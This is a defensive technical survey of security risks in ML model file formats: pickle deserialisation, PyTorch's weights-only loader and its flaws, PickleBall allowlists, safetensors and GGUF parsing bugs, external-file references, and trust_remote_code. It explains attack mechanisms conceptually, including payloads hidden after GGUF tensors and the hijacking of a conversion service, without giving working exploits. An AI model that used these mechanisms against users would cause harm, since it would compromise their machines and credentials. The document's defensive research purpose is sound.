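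*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists several formats that build on pickle under other names. Joblib, common among scikit-learn users, optimises pickle for large arrays. Dill extends it to objects that ordinary pickle rejects, such as some unnamed functions. Both inherit pickle's ability to call functions during loading. Nvidia's NeMo toolkit puts a PyTorch checkpoint inside a TAR archive, and PyTorch itself can open pickles in both TAR and ZIP files. Qin and colleagues therefore count a model as pickle-based if loading it requires interpreting at least one pickle stream, whatever the outer file format, which is consistent with classifying artifacts by what they execute.

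### How common pickles are

Kellas and colleagues measured formats and downloads on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last measurement, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle. The repositories with pickles received over 2.1 billion downloads a month, roughly 1.7 billion of them from repositories that also offered safetensors and more than 400 million from repositories with pickles alone.

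The 400 million figure is the better guide to how often people open pickles. Since transformers loads safetensors files by preference, many of the 1.7 billion downloads probably involved no unpickling. The pickle-only group included 29 of the hub's 100 most downloaded models. Its exact size is less clear, because the study's figure is 21% of models, but the 4,553 pickle-only repositories from which the researchers later drew a sample would be 27% of 16,661.

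A newer count gives a much lower share. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular one, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads, and Nvidia and IBM had also published pickles with over a million.

The newer study left out everything older than a year, so the drop from 44.9% to 9.3% does not by itself show a trend. It does suggest that most publishers of popular new models now choose other formats, while the older models remain on the hub and people keep downloading them. The studies also identified formats differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions. Qin and colleagues started with extensions, but for 1,266 suspected files without a valid scan result from Hugging Face, they checked the contents or tried loading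 them. Loading 580 of these did not involve a pickle, so a count by extension alone is probably somewhat too high.

Old pickles also spread to new repositories. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that people had fine-tuned a popular sentiment classifier, which security scanners have flagged, into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Large language models mostly come as safetensors or GGUF, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle that stored the training settings. Loading such a model normally doesn't open the extra file, but someone who wants to know how the model was trained might open it.

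### Allowlists and PyTorch's weights-only loader

Python's loader handles every import by name in a pickle through one method, `find_class`, which takes a module name and an object name and returns the object. A programmer can replace this method with one that checks the names against a list first. The example in the Python documentation permits five built-in types, including `set` and `complex`, and raises an error for everything else. It stops a direct call to the operating system's shell and an attempt to reach it by evaluating a string of Python. The documentation also warns that programmers must be careful about what they allow.

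PyTorch's weights-only loader applies this idea to checkpoints. It has its own implementation of the pickle machine and an allowlist of what a state dictionary needs, including tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and ordered dictionaries. PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` option in version 1.13, in late 2022, and made restricted loading the default in version 2.6. The allowlist changes between releases, so Qin and colleagues specify that their scanner uses the one from PyTorch 2.13.0. Users can add their own callables, but they have to work out which ones are safe.

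The loader has had two serious flaws. In one, an attacker could run commands even when a file was loaded with `weights_only=True`, which PyTorch's security guidance had treated as safe, according to Ji'an Zhou's report in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

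Zhou is also credited with finding the other flaw, which became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader did not check that opcodes for filling a dictionary were acting on a dictionary, or that the amount of tensor data in the archive matched the amount the file declared. A crafted checkpoint could corrupt the process's memory and possibly execute code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists its severity as 8.8. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. According to the GCVE database (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment only three days after the flaw became public.

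An allowlist controls only which functions a pickle can call. The loader still has to parse a complicated format, and it can have the same kinds of bugs as any other parser, as the 2026 flaw showed. The PyTorch version therefore matters even when the restricted loader is on, and in late 2026 a defender should use at least version 2.10.

### Models that the loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured how many existing models the weights-only loader would refuse. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and listed the callables in their pickles without running them. The analysis worked for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one pickle needed a callable outside the default allowlist. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study. Together they used 36 different forbidden callables, many from well-known libraries such as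 NumPy and transformers.

A repository counted as incompatible even if only one of its pickles failed, so the main weight files in some of the 219 may load normally. But the sample contained only popular repositories. Less popular ones may use more unusual callables, and their authors have less reason to update them.

Library maintainers have often already decided what to do when a load fails. All the flair models that Kellas and colleagues tested need callables outside PyTorch's allowlist, so flair's loading function switches the restricted loader off. This affects `ner-english-fast`, flair's name-finding model, which has had over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner flags some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was benign, but they had to review its operations by hand and read flair's source code to confirm that it needed them, which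 few users will do for every model.

The maintainers' choice is understandable, because the alternative would break every flair model that people already use. But it means PyTorch's safer default no longer protects flair's users, most of whom will not know that anyone changed it.

A similar problem appeared in PyTorch Image Models, Hugging Face's widely used collection of image-recognition models. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), advisory ZDI-26-523, reports that the library did not properly validate the checkpoints it read. Opening a malicious file could therefore run an attacker's code with the privileges of the user's process. Michael DePlante of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, notified the maintainers on 5 February 2026, and the advisory was published on 30 July. Version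 1.0.26 fixes the flaw. The weights-only loader had been PyTorch's default for about a year when DePlante reported the problem, so a safe default in PyTorch did not guarantee safe loading in a library built on it.

Application programmers do little to supplement the protections in model-loading libraries. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial scanner had flagged, for pickles and for other reasons. It found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. Programmers either explicitly switched protections off or relied on the defaults of the library they were calling. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and many of these references are to test models. Still, the study suggests that most people's protection depends entirely on the library's defaults.

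### PickleBall's approach

The weights-only loader has one default allowlist for all users. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between pickle implementations, notes that restricted loaders for machine learning are specialised to particular libraries. PickleBall derives a separate allowlist from each library's source code, which Kellas and colleagues assume is trustworthy. The person loading a model chooses which allowlist to use, since they usually know which library the model belongs to.

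The program that trained and saved the model would be a better source, but publishers rarely share it. Kellas and colleagues argue that the class definition in the library is a good substitute, because the saved object has to resemble what the library defines for other people's programs to use it.

The analysis produces one list of callables that a pickle may import and another of those it may also invoke. The paper's toy library has a class `Model` with one attribute, `weights`, which is an instance of the class `Tensor`. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name.

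1. The analysis starts with a queue that contains only `Model`.
2. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so the analysis adds `Model` to the permitted imports. It then queues any subclasses of `Model` and the classes of its attributes, which here means `Tensor`.
3. `Tensor` does have a `__reduce__` method, so the analysis adds `read_weights_to_tensor` to both lists. It would also queue the classes of the function's arguments, but the only argument is a string, which pickle can build without importing anything.
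4. The queue is empty, and the analysis stops.

A benign pickle from this library may import `Model` and `read_weights_to_tensor` but may call only `read_weights_to_tensor`. The pickle machine can still create an instance of `Model` through its `__new__` method, because that requires only permission to import the class.

Keeping the lists separate is important for safety because real libraries have hundreds of classes that might appear inside a model, and a single list would let a pickle call any of them with arbitrary arguments. Separate lists keep the set of callables that a pickle may invoke small. PickleBall also prevents `BUILD` from changing an object's recorded name or module, so a callable from the longer list can't be disguised as one from the shorter list.

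When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's `pickle` module and applies the lists. If the pickle imports something that is not permitted, PickleBall substitutes a stub for the object and continues loading. The stub only raises a security error if anything tries to call it or read from it. Kellas and colleagues call this lazy enforcement. Many models carry leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that nobody needs when using the model. Replacing these with stubs does no harm, whereas a strict loader would reject the whole file.

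### How well it worked

The test set of 336 models had 252 benign ones from 16 libraries, most of them popular, and 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to get past scanners. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded without an error and gave the same output on a test input as it did under ordinary pickle.

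PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), and the weights-only loader loaded 157 (62.3%). Neither let any malicious model execute its payload.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
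| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| **All** | **252** | **157** | **201** |

PickleBall's advantage over the weights-only loader comes entirely from four libraries that save more complex objects. Models from the other libraries contain little besides weights, so the weights-only loader already handles them. Among the four, PickleBall works on almost all flair models. It fails on 44 of the 63 models from the two versions of YOLO, out of 51 failures in total. Its overall success rate of 79.8% therefore depends heavily on how many models of each kind the researchers collected, and someone who works only with YOLO should expect a much lower rate.

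Under lazy enforcement, a model might load with a stub in it and then fail weeks later on an unusual input. The researchers tested for this by running the models that contained stubs on much larger collections of text, speech and photographs. Every model gave the same results as under ordinary pickle, and none used a stub.

The result for malicious models needs two qualifications. First, Qin and colleagues re-examined the collection and found that one of the 84, a sentiment model, was benign, which they confirmed by reading its pickle and running it in a sandbox. Both loaders therefore blocked 83 attacks and wrongly rejected one more harmless file. Second, all the attacks called functions that a legitimate model doesn't need, and allowlists are good at blocking such calls. None of the attacks relied on permitted callables alone.

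PickleBall adds little delay. Loading a pickle took 2.62% longer on average than with the version of pickle written in Python, with a median increase of 0.42 milliseconds. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so users would notice a somewhat larger difference. Generating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and never more than 30. They need to be regenerated only when the library changes, and its maintainers could do this once for everyone as part of each release.

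### Where the lists go wrong

Python code is hard to analyze because a variable can hold an object of any type, and a program can add attributes to an object at any time. PickleBall has to infer the types from the source code, and it can infer too many or too few.

If PickleBall misses a type, a benign model may fail. One flair model and three PyAnnote models failed because loading them used extra information that had been attached to an object after its creation. Another PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only for old files. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly, but PickleBall blocked a second pickle that they opened while processing their first input. These last failures show that the protection continues after the initial load, which is useful because an attacker could hide a payload in a later file.

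A policy inferred too broadly allows callables that no benign model needs. This happened in every library. The flair models imported 34 different callables, but their policy allowed 1,186. The YOLOv11 models imported 63, and their policy allowed 1,816. The lists of permitted invocations were much shorter, with 61 to 64 entries, although the models used at most 11.

Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their tool could read it, changing about ten to 100 lines in each. PyTorch was too complicated to analyse because much of it is in C, so they used the weights-only loader's allowlist for that part. Any mistake in that allowlist will also be in PickleBall's lists.

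The extra callables matter because an attacker might combine permitted ones to do something harmful. Attackers have done this to ordinary programs for decades by chaining functions the programs already contain. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, and they leave open whether one is possible. Huang and colleagues, whom they cite, found ways around allowlists in other kinds of software, but those methods relied heavily on loaders that let a pickle look up the attributes of objects it had imported. If a loader forbids this, an attacker has to search the permitted callables by hand for something useful.

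Attribute lookups also contribute to the failures with YOLO models, which the two research groups explain differently. Kellas and colleagues trace the failures to inconsistent names. For example, a model may refer to a class as `models.common.Conv` when the library's source code calls it `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. A table of equivalent names would fix that. Qin and colleagues point to unusual callables that the models use to rebuild some of their components, including Python's `getattr`, which fetches any attribute of an object by name. Adding `getattr` to an allowlist would be dangerous, because it could give a pickle access to functions that the list was meant to exclude.

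Both explanations may be right for different models. Where Qin and colleagues are right, a longer list will not help, because harmless and malicious pickles call the same function and differ only in the arguments they give it. A loader would have to check those arguments too, or the maintainers of YOLO could save weights and settings separately so that loading a model no longer required `getattr`.

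## Weight formats other than pickle

A pickle is dangerous because it can name functions for the loader to call. Safetensors and GGUF have no way to do this, so a malicious file in either format has to exploit a bug in the program that parses it. ONNX, TorchScript, TensorFlow's SavedModel and Keras files describe the model's computation as well as its weights, and in some cases that computation can access the user's files or run Python.

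### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a JSON header, followed by the header itself and then the tensors' raw bytes. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type (`dtype`), a shape, and the start and end positions of its data, counted from the start of the data section. The header may also hold free text under `__metadata__`. The format has no field that specifies a function or class for the loader to call.

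The source code of the reference loader, Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, includes a test that saves a single tensor called `attn.0`. The tensor holds six 32-bit numbers in a 1 × 2 × 3 arrangement, and its header is:

`{"attn.0":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

| Bytes of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64, which is the header's length |
| 8–71 | The header |
| 72–95 | The numbers 0.0 to 5.0, four bytes each |

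The data needs 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, which matches the offsets, and the whole file is 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes long. This header's length, 64 characters, is already a multiple of eight. The library pads other headers with spaces to reach a multiple of eight so that the data is aligned for the processor.

Before the loader returns any tensor, it checks that:

1. The file has at least eight bytes, and the header length they give is no more than 100 million and fits inside the file. The limit stops malformed files from exhausting memory, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.
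2. The header is valid text and valid JSON with the expected fields.
3. The first tensor starts at position 0, and every other tensor starts exactly where the one before it ended.
4. Each tensor's shape and number type require exactly as much space as its offsets give it. The loader watches for overflow as it multiplies.
5. The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file.

The Safetensors readme requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the check for this is commented out in the reference loader's source. JSON permits leading spaces, so the loader may accept a file that a stricter program rejects.

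Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, none of high severity, from two person-weeks of work in March 2023. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution. Hugging Face resolved nine of the findings within about a month. It addressed the tenth by banning empty tensors, but reverted the ban because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

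The most important finding was that other data could be appended to a valid file, because check 5 did not yet exist. The auditors built files that were valid as safetensors and also as a PDF, a ZIP archive or a Keras model. One program might load a harmless model from such a file while another loaded a backdoored one. Check 5 now prevents this. The auditors also described files whose opening bytes serve as both a header length and another format's signature. The limit on header length rules out some of these combinations but not all.

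Another finding was that two programs could read different tensors from the same file. The reference loader rejected JSON headers that used the same key twice, but many JSON parsers silently keep the first or the last copy. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that a future version replace JSON with a binary header. Hugging Face improved the documentation instead, so anyone writing a new parser still has to handle duplicate keys correctly. A scanner with its own JSON parser could therefore check different tensors from the ones the user loads.

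By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The project now belongs to that foundation, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may save models in this format. Older repositories have been slower to switch. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) found that PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common one in 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and still received updates in 2024.

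### GGUF

Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the GGUF specification, gives this layout for a file:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters `GGUF`, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named settings with their types and values, such as the architecture and the tokenizer's vocabulary |
| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and starting position |
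| Padding | Zero bytes up to the next multiple of the alignment |
| Tensor data | The weights |

Every tensor in a GGUF file must start at a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another multiple of eight. If the 24-byte tensor from the safetensors example came first, the next tensor would start at position 32, after eight bytes of padding.

The tensor table gives no end positions, and the specification gives no total length for the data section. A loader calculates each tensor's size from its dimensions and number type, then reads that many bytes from the starting position. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio therefore ignore anything after the last tensor, without a warning. Extra bytes there do nothing until another program reads them, but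 they can hold a complete piece of malware inside a working model, as happened in a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k.

Safetensors rejects such a file because it fails check 5. GGUF loaders could similarly find the end of the farthest tensor, allow for padding, and reject any file that continues past that point. A hub can make the same comparison without loading the model.

A rule like this would not prevent every kind of hiding, because an exact fit shows only that the header accounts for every byte. An attacker could declare the extra bytes as a tensor that the model never uses. Düzgün also mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the low bits of the weights, where small changes barely affect the model.

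### Memory bugs in GGUF parsers

llama.cpp, the main program for running GGUF models, is written in C and C++, languages that let a faulty program write outside the memory it has reserved. Because GGUF loaders calculate tensor sizes from numbers in the file, they are prone to integer overflow. A 64-bit integer wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so an absurdly large tensor can appear to need very little space. If the program reserves that little space and then writes more data into it, the file overwrites whatever is next in memory.

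OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an overflow of this kind in the function that opens GGUF files. The developers' fix did not cover all of the calculations. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), published in March, a file could still make the same function write at least 528 bytes of an attacker's data past the end of a buffer. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), from the same month, describes a different function that could report a size of about four megabytes for a tensor that was actually exabytes in size, and lists code execution as a possible result.

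Build b8146 of llama.cpp includes the fixes for all three. In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a report to a public mailing list, described further flaws in the C++ parser and in a separate Python reader, including a missing upper limit on the alignment. Its severity ratings are the reporter's own. Since new flaws keep appearing, a defender should run a current build rather than rely on b8146. Applications that bundle llama.cpp need their own updates.

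Turning a memory bug into reliable code execution usually takes much more skill than writing a malicious pickle, and an exploit may work only against particular builds. GGUF is still safer than pickle, but a server should open strangers' GGUF files in an isolated process.

Safetensors once had the same arithmetic mistake. Dahlgren and colleagues found that a tensor's calculated size could overflow and still match its offsets. But the library is written in Rust, which checks positions before reading, so the program would have crashed instead of corrupting memory. The damage from a malformed file therefore depends on the parser's programming language as well as the format.

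### Formats that carry computation

Some formats include a description of the model's operations, so users don't need the original source code. These operations may run during loading or not until the first inference call, so a load that finishes without incident is weak evidence that the file is harmless.

| Format | What loading can do | What the first inference call can do |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | Read the graph of operations and any external weight files | Execute the graph, including compiled custom operators that the user has registered |
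| TorchScript | Rebuild the model's objects, which can involve running some of its methods | Run a program that can use PyTorch's file operators |
| SavedModel | Restore the graph and run its initialisation steps | Run TensorFlow operations, including some that read and write files |
| Keras | Import the classes that the file names and, if permitted, rebuild stored Python functions | Call those functions |

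An ONNX file lists its operators by name, and the program that runs the model supplies the code for them. The standard operators do arithmetic and control the flow of the calculation, including loops, so a hostile graph can waste time or memory. To use a custom operator, which is one outside the standard, the user has to register a compiled library, because the ONNX file can't contain one. If a repository offers such a library alongside the model, registering it is an import and carries all the risks of running the publisher's native code.

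TorchScript is a restricted form of Python that PyTorch can compile models into. Its archives often have the same `.pt` extension as ordinary checkpoints, so Casey and colleagues told them apart by looking inside the ZIP file for a `code` folder or a `constants.pkl` file. TorchScript programs cannot import arbitrary Python modules, but they can call PyTorch's own operators, a few of which read or write files. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript, pickle and HDF5 among the formats that permit executable metadata or callbacks during deserialisation.

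SavedModel stores a graph of TensorFlow operations. The standard operations include file access, which data pipelines need. Writing a file can be enough to take over an account if another program later executes that file.

Similar operations can appear in TFLite, TensorFlow's format for phones and small devices. Promptfoo, which makes a model scanner, found a demonstration file on Hugging Face with operators for reading files, writing files and calling Python. Promptfoo overstates the risk for most users when it describes the Python operator as arbitrary Python execution. The operator calls a function that a Python program has already registered in the same process, and the model file does not contain the function's code. The file operators are a more plausible threat, but an application can run them only if it includes TensorFlow's optional extension for TFLite.

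A saved Keras model can contain Python code. Its Lambda layers wrap functions written by the model's author, and the file can store those functions in compiled form. Keras versions before 2.13 had no safe mode to stop them from being rebuilt and run, a weakness published in 2024 as CVE-2024-3660. Later versions refuse to load stored functions when `safe_mode` is on.

Most of the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in 2025 did not rely on a function stored in the file. Some files named a Python function already on the user's machine, and safe mode did not apply to files in the older HDF5 format. In another flaw, CVE-2025-9906, a crafted file could make Keras call its own function for turning off safe mode. Safe mode blocks one dangerous feature, but the rest of the loader still imports and calls things that the file names. A user who has the model's architecture in their own code can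 avoid most of these risks by loading only the weights.

### Formats that name other files

HDF5 is a general container for scientific data. Keras uses it for older whole-model files and for the weights inside newer `.keras` archives. A dataset in an HDF5 file can keep its values in external storage, in which case the HDF5 file records the name of another file and the position and length of the data in it. The other file can be of any type, because the HDF5 library reads its bytes as numbers. ONNX has a similar feature, called external data, because a single ONNX file can't exceed two gigabytes.

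Both features have legitimate uses, but a malicious model can use them to name a private file on the loading machine, such as one holding an access token. The loader then copies the file's contents into a tensor. None of the attacker's code runs, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous functions will miss the attack.

The attacker still needs to retrieve the tensor's contents. On a laptop, they may never leave the machine unless the user publishes a new copy of the model. A service that runs strangers' models is more exposed because its outputs can reveal the tensor's values. A conversion service may write the stolen bytes into a new weight file and return it to the attacker.

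In early 2026, Keras's maintainers fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-1669, which affected `.keras` files with external HDF5 datasets. ONNX had a similar flaw that allowed external data to lie outside the model's folder. Its developers fixed this in version 1.13.0 (CVE-2022-25882), but the check could still be bypassed up to and including version 1.15.0 (CVE-2024-27318). A loader should resolve the path of every external file, including any symbolic links, and refuse files outside the model's folder. Safetensors and GGUF headers avoid the problem because they give only positions within the same file.

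In this classification, external storage counts as a reference to the user's own disk rather than to another file on the hub. Inspecting the repository can reveal the reference but not what the loader will read from that disk.

### Converting pickles to safetensors

Converting a pickle requires loading it, so the person or service that converts it takes the risk for everyone who later downloads the safetensors copy. Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the hosted conversion Space, which submits its result as a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore. People can also run the same script on their own machines.

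Dahlgren and colleagues warned in 2023 that this script used PyTorch's unrestricted loader, so a malicious pickle could take over the machine during conversion. Hugging Face resolved the finding by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. These may help someone running the script by hand, but they don't protect an automated service, where nobody reads the warning.

In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, showed that the hosted Space had the same weakness. HiddenLayer submitted a crafted model and gained code execution inside the Space's container, which also held the access token for the official conversion bot. An attacker could have used the token to send pull requests under the bot's name to any repository on the hub. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token. In a copy of the environment, it also showed that malicious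 code could persist between visits and alter other people's models as they were converted.

As a safeguard, the script rejected any converted file whose size differed from the original by more than 1%. But this check ran after the pickle had loaded, in the same process, so HiddenLayer's pickle could replace the check before it ran. A pickle could do the same to any other check that shares a process with an unrestricted pickle loader. Hugging Face's *convert* page lists the Space as running and shows an update to the script almost three years after the Space's first files.

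A safer arrangement is to convert each model in a temporary container that holds no credentials and is cut off from the network once the file is downloaded. The converter should first try PyTorch's weights-only loader, which can load most checkpoints. A separate process can then check the resulting safetensors file and, if needed, upload it back to the hub with a token that code in the pickle could not have read.

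Safetensors stores only tensors and text, so converting a pickle of a whole model object loses its classes and other attachments unless someone supplies them as settings and code. Casey and colleagues found complaints about corrupted files, failed loads and worse results after conversion. They suggest that the format may affect the weights, but faults in the converter or the loading code could also explain the complaints. One likely cause is tied weights, where two layers share a tensor, because safetensors and PyTorch handle these differently. Comparing the outputs of the old and new files on the same inputs would catch most such errors, although the old file should run only in the isolated container.

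Most owners have not accepted the converted files. Casey and colleagues studied about 43,600 pull requests from the conversion tool and found that owners had merged 13.9% and left 83.5% open. They suggest that developers may not trust the tool. Neglect is at least as plausible, because anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, including one whose owner no longer checks it. The share of requests merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

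Even when owners accepted a conversion, they almost always kept the original file. Among the older repositories that Casey and colleagues examined, 98.7% of those with converted files still had the PyTorch version. Current versions of transformers normally load the safetensors copy, but an older version or a different library may specifically load `pytorch_model.bin`. Someone who reviews only the safetensors file would then miss the file that those users load.

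Deleting the pickle file would break older software, so owners have a reason to keep it. A deleted pickle remains in the repository's version history, and anyone who has pinned their download to an earlier version will still receive it. Users can protect themselves by setting their loader to accept only safetensors, so that a missing safetensors file causes an error instead of a fallback to pickle.

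## Python code and compiled kernels fetched with a model

A user whose loader accepts only safetensors may still run a stranger's code. Some repositories contain Python code for an architecture that the loading library lacks, and others supply compiled code that speeds up part of the calculation. The trust flag is supposed to block this code until the user agrees to run it. In 2026, researchers reported several ways around the flag, most of which worked because the software checked for consent in one place and imported the code in another.

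### How a settings file leads to Python code

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how to publish custom code, using an image-recognition model called ResNet as its example. The publisher writes one Python class for the configuration and one for the model, then registers both for automatic loading. When the publisher saves the model, transformers adds an `auto_map` field to `config.json`. For this model it would look like this:

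`"auto_map": {"AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig", "AutoModel": "modeling_resnet.ResnetModel"}`

Each entry pairs one of the library's general loading classes with a file and a class in the repository. A prefix can point to a different repository. When someone loads the model through `AutoModel`, the library does the following:

1. It reads `config.json` and looks up `AutoModel` in `auto_map`.
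2. It checks whether the user permits custom code.
3. It downloads `modeling_resnet.py`, along with any neighbouring files that this one imports, and copies them into a cache for Python modules. The path includes the 40-character hash of the repository's exact version, according to Hugging Face's statement to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.
4. It imports the file and retrieves the class `ResnetModel`.
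5. It builds the model from that class and fills in the weights.

The trust flag controls step 2. The load continues if the flag is `True` and stops with an error if it is `False`. If the user has not set it, transformers can prompt the user at the terminal to allow or refuse the code. The flag applies to every custom file that the call reaches and places no limits on what those files do once they run.

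Programmers sometimes set `trust_remote_code` just to avoid being asked whether to run a model's code. SemanticDiff's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* records that llama.cpp's developers did this in a script that runs a model in its original format. They reasoned that people who convert a model have chosen to download it and expect to run its code. That is probably true of the developers themselves, but someone who wants a GGUF copy because GGUF contains no Python may not expect it.

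A user can also avoid the flag by copying the Python files into their own project, reading them, and registering the classes with transformers by hand. The publisher's later changes then do not affect that user.

### PyTorch Hub

On PyTorch Hub, the publisher adds a `hubconf.py` file to a GitHub repository, and each function in it is an entry point unless its name begins with an underscore. When the user names a repository and an entry point, the library downloads the repository, imports `hubconf.py` and calls the function, which returns the model. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) compares this to importing an installed package. Even listing a repository's entry points requires the import, so the listing function has the same trust setting as the loading function.

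PyTorch Hub's `trust_repo` setting defaults to `"check"`, which makes the library ask the user about any repository that isn't on the list of those already approved. `False` also makes it ask, whereas in transformers `False` makes the library refuse. `True` adds the repository to the list without asking. An earlier edition of PyTorch's documentation describes an older default that only printed a warning. Debian's `hub.py` also has a built-in list of four trusted owners, including `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`.

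Approval covers every version of a repository, including those the owner publishes later. Users can request a branch or a tag, but the owner can point either to new code.

The helper function that `hubconf.py` files use to download weights defaults to `weights_only=False`. Unlike PyTorch's main loading function, it still unpickles without restrictions unless the programmer changes that setting. A malicious publisher gains little from this, because their Python is already running. The default matters more when an honest publisher's code downloads weights from a server that an attacker has taken over.

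### How many repositories contain custom code

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom code on five hubs.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

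In total, 46,097 repositories have custom code, which the paper rounds to about 45,000. The total probably includes duplicates. OpenCSG gained 4,876 of its 6,165 repositories in June and August 2024, and the researchers attribute the August peak to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites. The total may also include repositories that never run their own code when loaded, because having a file called `__init__.py` was enough to be counted, and many ordinary Python projects have one.

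On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. The cause of this growth is unclear. Siddiq and colleagues link the April peak to the releases of Llama 4 and Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 came out on 29 April, too late to account for much of the month's total. They also mention GGUF conversions as a cause, but these do not need Python files.

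About 64% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face are for text generation. The study counted repositories, not downloads, so it doesn't measure what share of model loads involve custom code. That share could be well above 1.74%, because some prominent models, such as DeepSeek-R1, need custom code.

### What the code analysis shows

Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools on the 67,009 Python files that a load can reach. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure code, and YARA compares files with signatures, many of them from known malware. The table gives the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something.

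| Hub | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.15% | 38.46% | none | 11.53% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.00% | 12.50% | none | 75.00% |

These figures do not support a ranking of the hubs. Among the three large hubs, OpenCSG has the highest share under Bandit and the lowest under every other tool. The percentages for the two small hubs are based on only a few repositories.

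Most of the alerts are also weak evidence of danger. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts were for `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false. Model code uses them to check, for example, that a tensor has the right shape. Another 10,097 alerts, or 11%, were for hard-coded passwords. Most of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit looks for text assigned to variables whose names contain words like "password" or "token", and tokenizer code has many names like `pad_token`.

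CodeQL may also have misclassified tokens of text as access tokens. Over 98% of its alerts on Hugging Face were for "timing attack against secret", a weakness in which the time a program takes to compare two values reveals a secret one. A language model's code has few reasons to compare secrets, so misclassified tokens seem a more likely cause than the poor security habits that Siddiq and colleagues infer.

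Other alerts deserve more attention. Of the weaknesses Semgrep classified on Hugging Face, it labelled 65% as unsafe deserialisation and 19% as evaluating text as code. Bandit found 3,803 downloads from the hub that did not specify an exact version. On PyTorch Hub, its most common class of weakness was running operating-system commands (42 alerts).

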